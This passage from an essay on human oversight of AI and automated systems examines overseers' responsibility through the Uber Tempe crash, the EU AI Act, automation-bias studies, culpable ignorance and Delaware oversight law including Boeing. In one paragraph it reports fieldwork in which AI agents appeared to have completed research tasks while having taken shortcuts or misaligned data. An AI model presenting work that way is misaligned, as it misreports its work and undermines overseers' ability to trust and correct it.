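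Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, combines this with "vigilance decrement," the tendency of people to get worse at noticing anomalies when they watch passively for a long time. A more reliable system can therefore be harder to supervise, because its overseer rarely sees the errors that would keep her alert.

This shows a limitation of Clarke's condition. A drowsy overseer could have stopped the system if she had intended to, but she never formed the intention because she never noticed the fault. To judge how much power she really had, we should also ask whether a conscientious person in her seat would probably have noticed the fault in time. If hardly anyone would have, we can learn little about her from the fact that the button worked, and rather more about whoever designed her job.

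Madeleine Elish, who studied the history of aircraft autopilots, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. She observed that people kept holding pilots responsible for flights as autopilots took over more of the flying. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Many accounts stressed the operators' errors, but the control room's displays didn't show the operators everything that was failing.

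The term doesn't apply to every operator who takes the blame for a machine's failure, because an operator may have had a good deal of control and misused it. That possibility makes the best-known recent example difficult to classify.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was sitting behind the wheel of an Uber test car as it drove itself through Tempe, Arizona. Her job was to take over if it made a mistake. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, who was wheeling a bicycle across the road away from any crossing.

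According to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 100 metres in that time. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article, says that about 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software planned to swerve around what it had classed as a stationary object, then identified a moving bicycle and dropped the plan. The article also says Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because these behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow gradually. It alerted Vasquez about 0.2 seconds before the impact, when it was less than four metres from Herzberg.

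A camera inside the car showed Vasquez glancing down towards where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video, but she said she had been monitoring the system's display. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact.

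Uber was in turn supposed to supervise Vasquez. Fortune reported that Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. The unit running the tests had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan. Managers could review recordings of their drivers, but according to the NTSB they rarely did. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed them all to an inadequate safety culture.

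Arizona had welcomed companies that wanted to test such cars, and it didn't require them to pass a safety review first. The NTSB listed the state transportation department's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. It also criticised the state for still having no safety-focused approval process by the time of the report.

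Only Vasquez faced prosecution. In 2019 a county prosecutor announced no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

Writers on AI often call Vasquez a moral crumple zone, which is partly right. But she had a view of the road and a working brake. Unlike John among the sharks, she could probably have prevented the death or made the collision less severe, if the NTSB is right. She would have had no real power if her only warning had been the alert 0.2 seconds before impact, but her job was to watch the road so that she wouldn't need an alert.

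Uber couldn't have braked for Vasquez that night, but it could have kept a second person in the car, reviewed the recordings and disciplined drivers who used their phones. It also had good reason to expect that someone alone in a car that mostly drives itself would stop paying attention. Her fault doesn't reduce Uber's, because guarding against lapses like hers was part of Uber's job. The charge against Vasquez is therefore easier to defend than the decision to charge nobody else.

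### What the EU AI Act requires

European legislators have tried to ensure that overseers have real power. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mainly about design. The provider, usually the company that develops a high-risk AI system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
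- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system; and
- intervene or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk.

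Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. These duties were due to begin to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

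An overseer can have the powers in Article 14 and still have little influence. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements by how far a person can change what a system produces. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only stop the process. In "endpoint action", the machine does its part and a person completes the task. In "involved interaction", the two pass the work back and forth. With a route planner, for example, the driver might accept or reject a single route, choose among several, or answer a series of questions that shape the route.

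Chiodo and colleagues expect involved interaction to bring the greatest benefits, but warn that it makes responsibility harder to assign afterwards. The power to stop a system can still be enough on its own. It would have been enough for Holt, because suspending the software would have protected the patient. But it would be of little use to someone who oversees software that ranks job applicants unfairly and can only halt all hiring or let the ranking stand.

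### Evidence on whether oversight works

In a 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate and shield agencies and vendors from accountability. Some more recent studies that tested people with newer systems support his worry.

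A randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

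The trial was small, and doctors might take more care with real patients. It also didn't compare the doctors with an AI that nobody checked, so it doesn't show that their oversight was useless, and they seem to have caught some of the errors. But the trial suggests that training people to be critical of AI, which Article 26 seems partly intended to ensure, doesn't remove automation bias.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. They had real authority to override the AI, but it didn't protect applicants from discrimination. An overseer who sees one application at a time may be unable to notice a pattern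 of discrimination across hundreds.

Evidence about AI agents is less quantitative. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents on ordinary research tasks. An agent could appear to have completed a task when it had taken a shortcut or misaligned the data, and the researchers discovered this only when they reviewed the work closely. Passi and Singh conclude that overseers can intervene in time only if they know the system well enough, see enough of what it does and have meaningful control over it. This fieldwork covers one type of workplace, so it can't show how often oversight fails elsewhere. But it explains how oversight can fail even when overseers have every formal power, such as a pause button, because they can't tell when to use it.

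None of these studies shows that human oversight can't work. Gaube and colleagues propose defining oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, and a person who catches half of a system's errors may well do that. But an organisation that appoints an overseer now has good reason not to assume that she will catch them all.

### Appointing an overseer without power

Suppose a bank uses software to reject loan applications and appoints Okafor to oversee it. Her contract says that she may override any rejection. In practice she has to review 400 a day, which leaves about a minute for each, and she can't open the applicants' documents. Her manager also marks her down if she overrides more than 2 per cent. Over a year the software wrongly rejects hundreds of people. When they complain, the bank replies that a human approved every decision.

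The reply is unconvincing. The bank had a duty to applicants to handle their applications carefully, and it had the power to do so. Okafor could have carried out that duty for the bank only if it had given her the time, information and freedom to do the work. It gave her just a title, so the bank kept both the power and the responsibility. It would be odd if the bank could escape liability by delegating to someone without real authority, when Park could not escape it by delegating to people who had that authority.

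Htin argues that the law should treat it as negligence to put a person in such a role without designing it around human abilities. The argument uses a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which someone is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss (B < P × L). The bank's burden in giving Okafor more time might be a few extra salaries, whereas no amount of effort would let Okafor do 400 careful reviews a day. Htin gives the more extreme example of software that detects tumours from patterns no doctor can see. A doctor asked to verify each result could not do so, but the hospital could test the software before using it, or decide not to use it.

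Okafor is still partly responsible, because she puts her name to reviews that she knows are worthless, which helps the bank mislead its customers. She can't be responsible for failing to correct most of the rejections, but she can tell her manager that the job is impossible, record which files she didn't really check, and refuse to describe them as reviewed. If she needs the salary and expects to lose her job for complaining, she is less to blame for staying quiet, though probably still partly to blame.

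The claim is harder to defend when the appointer believes in good faith that the overseer's power is real. A hospital might buy software with a stop button that the vendor has tested and certified, but the button fails when a safety officer presses it. The hospital has done nothing like what the bank did, and whether it is to blame depends on whether it should have tested the button itself. The vendor may be more to blame, since it made the button. The claim holds most clearly when the appointer knows, or could easily find out, that the overseer can't do the job.

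Power also comes in degrees. Vasquez had less power than her job description implied, since hardly anyone can stay alert indefinitely in a car that drives itself, but she had far more than Okafor. An overseer with partial power is responsible for using it, but whoever appointed her is still responsible for the weaknesses they built into the role.

Whoever appoints an overseer without real power therefore keeps responsibility for what the overseer couldn't do, provided the appointer had that responsibility to begin with. If a legislature requires banks to appoint overseers and a bank appoints one without power, the legislature doesn't become responsible for every bad loan decision, though it may be to blame for writing a law that banks can satisfy just by giving someone the title.

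### Answerable without fault

Those who appoint an overseer for an AI agent can't give her much power over its individual actions, even if they want to. Baum and colleagues therefore look for power before the agent acts, when the person who deploys it sets its limits, and afterward, when she inspects what it did and revises those limits. She is answerable for harm of the kind her role required her to prevent, even if her limits were sensible and she inspected the agent's work carefully.

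They call this "strict moral answerability", by analogy with offences that a person can commit without intention, recklessness or negligence. The deployer has a duty to give an account, and is open to blame only if that account is poor. Suppose the research leader's software secretary keeps declining meetings with the same student until the student has had no supervision for weeks, though no single refusal looked wrong. The student may still demand an explanation from the leader, even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed the student's requests. The leader can give a good answer if she told the agent to protect supervision time and checked its record at sensible intervals, but not if she never opened the record.

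The provider may have to answer too. Baum and colleagues hold the deployer responsible for poorly chosen limits and skipped inspections, and the provider responsible for a system that can't properly represent the deployer's limits or doesn't obey them. They argue that holding one person more responsible doesn't make another less so, and the deployer and the provider may each be fully answerable for the same harm.

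The obvious objection is that this detaches responsibility from control. Two research leaders might set identical limits on identical agents and inspect them equally often. If one agent leaks a confidential manuscript because of an odd exchange that nobody could have predicted, and the other doesn't, only the first leader has a leak to answer for, even though both exercised the same control. If control is what makes it fair to hold people responsible, luck seems to have decided which leader is responsible.

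Baum and colleagues reply that answerability doesn't depend on luck, because both leaders are answerable for what their agents do within the scope of their roles, however things turn out. Luck can affect whether a leader's answer amounts to a justification, an excuse or neither, but they distinguish faulty limits from a blameless failure to anticipate what happened. If the limits were adequate, the first leader has a complete justification and is no more blameworthy than the second. They are right that a leader can owe an account without being to blame, just as Reyes owed the family one after a week in which she did everything right. But in practice only the leader whose agent leaked something is likely to face questions, and an investigation may take months and damage her career even if it clears her. Institutions that adopt strict answerability should therefore keep the demand for an explanation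 separate from any disciplinary process.

Their account also assumes that the deployer had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The research leader had one because she chose to use the agent and wrote its limits, but an assistant whose university requires her to use the agent, with limits she can't change, did not. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that employers and regulators may restrict what a deployer can write, but they treat this as a condition outside their theory, when it ought to affect whom the theory applies to. In the assistant's case, the university should count as the deployer, and she should answer only for what she could still do, such as reporting problems she saw.

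With that restriction, strict answerability still ties responsibility to control, but the relevant control comes earlier. Suppose John had been the lifeguard on the beach with the sharks. Once the child was in trouble he could do nothing, so he is not responsible for failing to swim out. The child's parents could still ask him whether he had looked for sharks that morning, and why the beach was open. If only the council could close beaches, they would have to ask the council why it was open. Baum and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about agents that nobody can yet oversee properly. They argue that the person who can decide whether to deploy such an agent should wait.

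## Knowledge: what an overseer knew, should have known or avoided learning

When the patient lost his speech, neither Holt nor Reyes knew that the software was ranking faint bleeds too low. On Thompson's criteria, this excuses Reyes but not Holt, whose ignorance was negligent. Overseers who get into trouble usually say that nobody told them, so their responsibility depends largely on what they should have found out for themselves.

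### Four states of knowledge

Suppose Holt's hospital has two other safety officers, Adeyemi and Reyes. Adeyemi opens the morning file, sees that the software has put several bleeds at the back of the queue, and goes home without suspending the software. She has actual knowledge of the fault. Holt, who does not open the file, has constructive knowledge, meaning others may treat him as if he knew about the fault because he should have found it. Reyes makes every check she is supposed to make, has no reason to make another, and does not find the fault, so her ignorance is innocent.

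Brandt's case is harder to classify. Two radiologists tell him over lunch that the software seems to be missing bleeds. He asks the IT department to hold back his files until the end of the month so that he can say he never saw them. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court said that a person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that its fryer was a copy. The Court held that a jury could find the company wilfully blind to the infringement.

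Holt isn't wilfully blind, however lazy he is, because he doesn't suspect anything. The American test fits overseers poorly because it requires deliberate action, and an overseer can usually stay ignorant just by not asking. In *The Star Sea* (2001), a shipping insurance case, the House of Lords required a suspicion about specific facts and a deliberate decision not to confirm it. Under that test, Brandt would have been wilfully blind even if he had left the IT department alone and just decided not to look.

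Whether Brandt is as bad as Adeyemi depends on why he didn't find out. The legal philosopher David Luban distinguishes a fox, who arranges not to know so that he can carry on and deny it later, from an ostrich, who can't face finding out but would do the right thing if she did. If Brandt is a fox, he seems at least as bad as Adeyemi, since he would have left the software running even if he had known, and he has also prepared an excuse. If Brandt is an ostrich, the patient is no better off, but Brandt is probably somewhat less bad than Adeyemi.

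Constructive knowledge is the easiest of these ideas to misuse because it is a judgment about what an overseer would have learned by doing her job properly, not a description of what she actually knew. People who know the outcome tend to overestimate how obvious the warnings were, so it helps to ask what a careful overseer would have concluded from the information available before anyone was hurt.

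### Can someone be to blame for not noticing?

Lund is working a night shift in the control room of a chemical plant when a yellow light shows that the pressure in a tank is rising. The light stays on in plain view for four minutes, but she doesn't register it. The tank ruptures and burns a worker. Lund never decided to ignore the light, and philosophers disagree about whether that clears her of blame.

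Holly Smith's answer, in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), is to look for something that happened earlier. Her example is a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He doesn't know the treatment is dangerous, but he would have known if he had read his medical journals. Smith separates the "benighting" act, in which he fails to inform himself, from the later act that he does unwittingly. He is culpably ignorant if he is to blame for the benighting act. By this reasoning Lund is to blame if she had muted the alarm's buzzer at midnight to get some peace, or come to work after two nights without sleep. If she had arrived rested, left the buzzer on and was watching the screens as her training told her to, there is nothing earlier to blame her for. (It is a further question whether the worker's burns make Lund more blameworthy than a colleague who muted the buzzer on a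 quiet night, and that one belongs to the debate about moral luck.)

Gideon Rosen accepts that blame for ignorance must start somewhere earlier, and argues that this makes it very hard to blame anyone with confidence. His argument, from two papers in 2003 and 2004, runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if she is to blame for being ignorant.
2. She is to blame for being ignorant only if her ignorance resulted from an earlier failure, such as not checking, for which she is to blame.
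3. If she didn't realise that the earlier failure was wrong, she was ignorant then too, and the same question arises again.
4. So the blame has to start with something she did while believing that she shouldn't do it.

Philosophers call acting against one's own judgment akrasia, or weakness of will. Rosen doesn't deny that it happens, but he thinks it is hard to tell apart from the more ordinary case of briefly changing one's mind. Lund may have muted the buzzer while thinking "I really shouldn't". Or she may have persuaded herself, just long enough to press the button, that muting it was harmless because there had been so many false alarms. In that case she wasn't acting against her own judgment. Nobody watching her could tell which had happened, and she may not be sure herself.

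Rosen's starting point is easier to find in an overseer than in most people, because somebody has told her what to check and usually made her sign for it. But Holt, who knew that the rules required him to open the file, may still have believed on Tuesday that skipping it once was fine. If Rosen is right, an overseer so complacent that he no longer thinks to check is harder to blame than one who still feels guilty about not checking. The patient's family would probably find that hard to accept, which gives some reason to doubt Rosen's second premise.

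George Sher rejects that premise. In *Who Knew?* (2009), he describes Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A quarrel at the school distracts her, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. She did nothing wrong earlier that explains the lapse, yet most people think she is to blame. Sher argues that someone can be responsible for an act she failed to recognise as wrong if she had evidence that it was wrong, her failure falls below a standard that applies to her, and the failure comes from the attitudes and traits that make her the person she is. Lund could then be to blame even if she was rested and left the buzzer on, if she missed the light because of something like her habitual lack of interest in yellow alarms. She wouldn't be to blame if she had missed it because of a stroke.

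Greenberg's *'But What Does that Say About Me?'* describes a simpler test from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who asked whether the person had the normal physical and mental capacities to do what the law required, and a fair opportunity to use them. Someone with a normal memory who forgets could have remembered, just as someone who lies could have told the truth. Joseph Raz, Hart's student, puts more weight on how a capacity fails. A driver who forgets to check his brakes is responsible for the collision that follows because remembering was within his "domain of secure competence", the range of things he can do easily. If dementia had made him unable to remember, he wouldn't be responsible.

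Greenberg thinks both theories leave something out. Although Lund could have noticed the light, he holds that missing it reflects badly on her only if it shows ill will or too little good will. Suppose she had just heard that her son was in hospital. She would still have had the capacity to notice the light, but her lapse would be weak evidence that she cared too little about the workers in the plant.

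Raz's idea of secure competence seems the most useful of these for overseers, because their work often falls outside it. Vigilance fades over a long shift, so a lapse in Lund's sixth hour may be almost inevitable for anyone doing her job. But if nearly every trained monitor would have seen the light, "I didn't notice" is a poor excuse, because her job is to notice. In that case, her attitude affects how much blame she deserves. On any of these views, she can still owe the injured worker an explanation.

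Senior officials rarely see the alarm themselves. Thompson argues that their ignorance is still no excuse if they should have known that mistakes of the kind their subordinates made were likely, whether or not they should have foreseen the particular one. The manager of Lund's plant couldn't have predicted that Lund would miss a light at ten past three on a Thursday, but he should know that tired people miss lights. Likewise, an oil executive who pays crews to finish quickly should expect some of them to cut corners on safety. Thompson also thinks the standard of care should rise with the stakes for society, and that overseers should learn about patterns that haven't yet caused trouble.

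### What directors must find out under Delaware law

The best-developed law on what overseers must know concerns company directors, and much of it comes from Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. Shareholders of a Delaware company can sue its directors on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, and any money recovered goes to the company.

Employees of Allis-Chalmers, a manufacturer, fixed prices for electrical equipment. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the company's directors weren't liable, because they had no duty to set up a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect.

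After the *Caremark* decision (1996), directors could no longer simply wait until something made them suspicious. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. In approving a settlement of the shareholders' suit, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting such problems to them. He also called the claim that directors had failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

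Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach. A bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026) summarises the ruling as holding that directors may be liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. The second ground covers directors who ignore warnings that something is seriously wrong, known as red flags. The bank's directors won because they had a reasonable reporting system.

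*Stone* also placed this duty under loyalty instead of care. A Delaware company's charter can exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Shareholders who sue over poor oversight must therefore show bad faith, meaning that the director knew she was neglecting her duty. Even gross negligence isn't enough. This is close to what Rosen requires for blame, but Delaware's judges are more willing than Rosen to infer such knowledge from conduct. If a failure is complete enough, they can conclude that the directors must have realised they weren't doing their job.

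The court drew that kind of inference in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Listeria in Blue Bell ice cream had killed three people. The company made only ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical", yet according to the complaint the board had no food safety committee and no process for management to report to it on the subject. The minutes recorded no discussion of food safety, even while managers were receiving positive listeria tests. The court let the claim proceed. The directors couldn't defend themselves by saying they had never seen the tests, because they had made no effort to ensure that the results reached them.

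*Marchand* only allowed the shareholders to proceed with their claim, and they did not get a trial for several more years. Another oversight claim, over privacy at Meta, reached trial first, in July 2025, and the parties settled the next day. Yehonatan Shiman, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calls it perhaps the first such trial of a public company's directors. The Blue Bell trial ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would very probably win, though their testimony about the company's reporting system, "or lack thereof", had surprised the court.

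Officers, the executives who run the company day to day, owe the same duty. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster decided this in January 2023 in the *McDonald's* case, in which shareholders alleged that the company's head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had committed some himself. An officer's duty usually covers only his own area, so a head of human resources needn't watch the accounts, but he must report warnings in his area to the chief executive or the board. Like directors, officers are liable only for bad faith. About five weeks later, Laster dismissed the claim against the McDonald's directors because they had responded once they learned of the problem.

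### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. Both involved flight-control software called MCAS, and two overseers, Boeing's board and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), later had to explain what they had known about it.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS corrected this by pushing the nose down. It relied on a single sensor for the aircraft's angle, so when that sensor failed, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, but later extended it to low speeds, such as those just after take-off, and let it move the tail much further.

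The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group decides how much training pilots need for a new model. Boeing wanted the group to require only a short computer course for the 737 MAX, and had promised Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator sessions. In early 2016, Boeing asked the group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the group agreed, believing that MCAS worked only at high speed. That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX discovered in a simulator that MCAS now also worked at low speed. He told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators.

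In January 2021 Boeing accepted a statement of facts as part of a deal with the Justice Department that cost it more than $2.5 billion. According to that statement, the two pilots then concealed the change from the group, whose final report in 2017 didn't mention MCAS. Airlines' manuals and training materials therefore didn't mention it either, and many pilots learned that it existed only after the first crash. (A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept him in the dark.)

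The board knew even less than the regulator. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let a shareholders' suit against Boeing's directors go ahead. Assuming, as judges do at that stage, that the complaint was accurate, she found that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes. The board didn't discuss safety regularly, and no procedure required managers to report on it. Employees had complained to managers about the MAX, but their complaints didn't reach the directors. The board's first call about the Lion Air crash took place more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. The directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and left it in service.

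Zurn allowed the claim by both routes. The board had no reporting system for safety, and it treated the first crash as a publicity problem rather than a red flag. She cited the directors' own words as part of the evidence of bad faith, since some of them had recognised that the board should have been monitoring safety and had publicly exaggerated how much it did. The case settled before trial, and the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, which *Duty of Oversight* (2026) describes as one of the largest settlements of its kind. None of this was for the passengers' families, who had to bring their own claims against the company.

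Zurn also decided a later Boeing case. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed its bolts to repair a defect and never recorded the removal or put them back. Shareholders sued again, but by then the board had a committee for aerospace safety and received frequent reports. In August 2026 Zurn, by then a justice of the state's Supreme Court, dismissed the suit. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, 95 pages of the complaint described routine reports to the board, which the shareholders presented as dozens of red flags about suppliers, inexperienced workers and weak quality control. In Zurn's view, a red flag must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies conscious disregard of duty. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing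 Caremark Claims* (2026) adds that the warning must also relate closely to the harm that followed.

This is a stricter standard than Thompson's. Missing bolts are the *kind* of mistake to expect from inexperienced workers and weak quality control, and the board knew about both. Thompson would at least ask whether the directors took reasonable precautions. Zurn asked whether they had acted in bad faith. A board that receives reports about a risk and tries to reduce it has not acted in bad faith, even if it does this badly. Her ruling therefore leaves open whether the directors deserve some blame.

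### When being deceived is an excuse

The officials in the Aircraft Evaluation Group had a good excuse, because they had asked what MCAS did and people whose job was to tell them misled them. More generally, deception excuses an overseer for believing something false if a careful person in the same role would have believed it too.

That standard demands more of an overseer than of a customer. Organisations appoint inspectors partly because the people they inspect may hide things. If officials should anticipate common kinds of mistake, as Thompson argues, they should also anticipate common kinds of deception. A restaurant inspector who announces every visit a week ahead and always finds a clean kitchen can't excuse herself by saying that the chef deceived her.

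The FAA as a whole has a weaker excuse than the group. Boeing's deal with the Justice Department records that other Boeing employees told the FAA officials judging whether the MAX was airworthy about the change to MCAS. One FAA office therefore had the information while another was deciding on training without it. The officials who set the training couldn't have used what their colleagues knew, but those who ran the agency could have made sure that the two offices shared information. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Thompson notes that overseers learn most about an organisation from friends inside it, and so tend to lose independence as they gain knowledge. An agency that relies on the company's engineers gains their expertise but runs a greater risk of being misled.

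An excuse of this kind also expires. After the Lion Air crash the FAA learned what MCAS could do, and in December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Whatever explains that decision, it can't be Boeing's silence in 2016. (What overseers must do with such knowledge is a separate question.)

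Boeing's directors can't easily blame deception for their ignorance before the first crash, because they hadn't asked the questions that someone might have answered falsely. They could perhaps argue that a safety committee would have made no difference, since anyone willing to mislead the FAA might have misled the committee as well. If so, the lack of a committee may not have contributed to the first crash, but the directors are still to blame for not setting one up. The argument doesn't work for the second crash, because by then 189 people were dead and the directors accepted the word of managers who had a strong interest in defending the aircraft.

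Deception and poor oversight often occur together, and a court can hold different people responsible for each. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures* describes a January 2026 ruling in a case where shareholders of eXp World Holdings alleged that the chief executive had concealed credible reports of sexual assault. The court let claims proceed against him for the alleged concealment and against certain directors and officers for failing to respond to red flags, so his alleged concealment didn't automatically clear those who had other warnings.

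A safety committee at an AI company faces the same difficulty if it hears about test results only from the executives who want to launch. If they hide a bad result, the committee may say the executives deceived it. That excuse is reasonably good if the committee had also asked to hear from the staff who ran the tests, but rather poor if it never thought to ask.

### Claims about AI

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk.

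Shareholders have begun to bring related claims elsewhere. In April 2026 one sued the directors and officers of the software company Adobe in a federal court in California. According to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' liability, the complaint alleges that they knew the company was training its language models on a dataset of pirated books and thought it easier to ask for forgiveness than approval. In June a shareholder brought a similar suit against 14 of Microsoft's directors and officers, alleging that the board received regular reports on the company's AI strategy and approved the key decisions, according to a later post on The D&O Diary (2026). *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026) describes a suit against the board of Google's parent company over the company's use of creative works, images and voiceprints. These are allegations, and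 derivative suits often fail before trial.

All three suits concern data that the companies allegedly had no right to use, which makes them easier to fit into existing law than a claim about dangerous AI would be. Directors have no discretion to let a company break the law, but they have wide discretion over business risks. ABC News' *Meta attorneys ask judge to dismiss shareholder suit* reported on a hearing in another suit against Meta, about human trafficking and child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Laster noted there that lawyers disagree about whether the duty of oversight covers business risks at all. He added that if any business risk could trigger it, "a massive child porn problem might be a good one". If an AI company's board never asked whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid, and no law required the company to test for this, its shareholders might have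 no claim, even though the board would have neglected a more serious risk than copyright infringement.

### Does the law reward not looking?

The suits against Adobe and Microsoft rely heavily on what the directors allegedly knew. If knowledge makes overseers easier to blame, they seem to have a reason to avoid it. A director might ask for fewer reports, or a safety reviewer might leave out a test because she doesn't want its result on file.

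Criminal law is particularly open to this objection. Buell (2017), in *The Responsibility Gap in Corporate Crime*, imagines Albert, who runs a company that makes industrial gas. One morning he skips work to play golf and drink scotch, as he often does. While he is out, ageing equipment causes the plant to explode, killing everyone inside. Albert has behaved disgracefully, but Buell thinks traditional criminal law can't punish him, since he did nothing and knew nothing. Real cases are usually less stark. The chief of Wells Fargo resigned after staff opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Buell writes that the chief had received at most a couple of warnings, perhaps buried in a large amount of other information.

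The usual reply is that a duty to inquire removes the reward for ignorance. If Albert must find out his plant's condition, staying on the golf course is itself a breach. Delaware law moved in this direction when *Caremark* replaced the 1963 rule. The doctrine of wilful blindness similarly removes the reward for people like Brandt, who suspect something and avoid confirming it.

The reply is right in principle, but it works only if the penalty for not looking is heavy enough. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a test will reveal a serious fault, and she knows she wouldn't dare report it. Her profession bans people for ten years if they knowingly hide a fault, and for one year if they skip a test. If she is certain to be caught either way, her expected ban is two years if she tests (0.2 × 10) and one year if she doesn't, so she does better by skipping the test. The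 ban for skipping would have to be at least two years to change this, and at least four if investigators caught only half of those who skip.

This calculation matters only to an overseer who expects to find a problem and do nothing about it. One who means to act on what she finds has little to fear from knowing, unless others later decide that she didn't do enough. The second Boeing suit shows why she might worry, because the shareholders drew their 95 pages from the reports that the reformed board had requested. If Zurn had accepted that every report of a risk was a red flag, boards would have had a reason to request fewer reports again. Zurn's high standard may let some poor directors escape liability, but it also protects directors who ask about risks.

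The weak point in Delaware law is its other route to liability, which applies only if a board "utterly" failed to set up a reporting system. A committee that meets twice a year and asks no difficult questions may be enough to avoid liability. Boards then still have some incentive not to look very hard.

The rule in *Park* goes much further, because prosecutors needn't show that the executive knew about the violation. This entirely removes the reward for not knowing. Buell finds the rule objectionable but perhaps bearable while it covers only minor offences in a few areas, such as food and drugs. He opposes extending it to serious crimes, since the law would then punish people severely without showing that they did or knew anything wrong. He would rather change how large companies are designed and regulated. His worry is mainly about prison, so it has less force against dismissing Albert,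 making him repay his salary or barring him from running another chemical plant. A duty to inquire could justify all of these without proof of what he knew.

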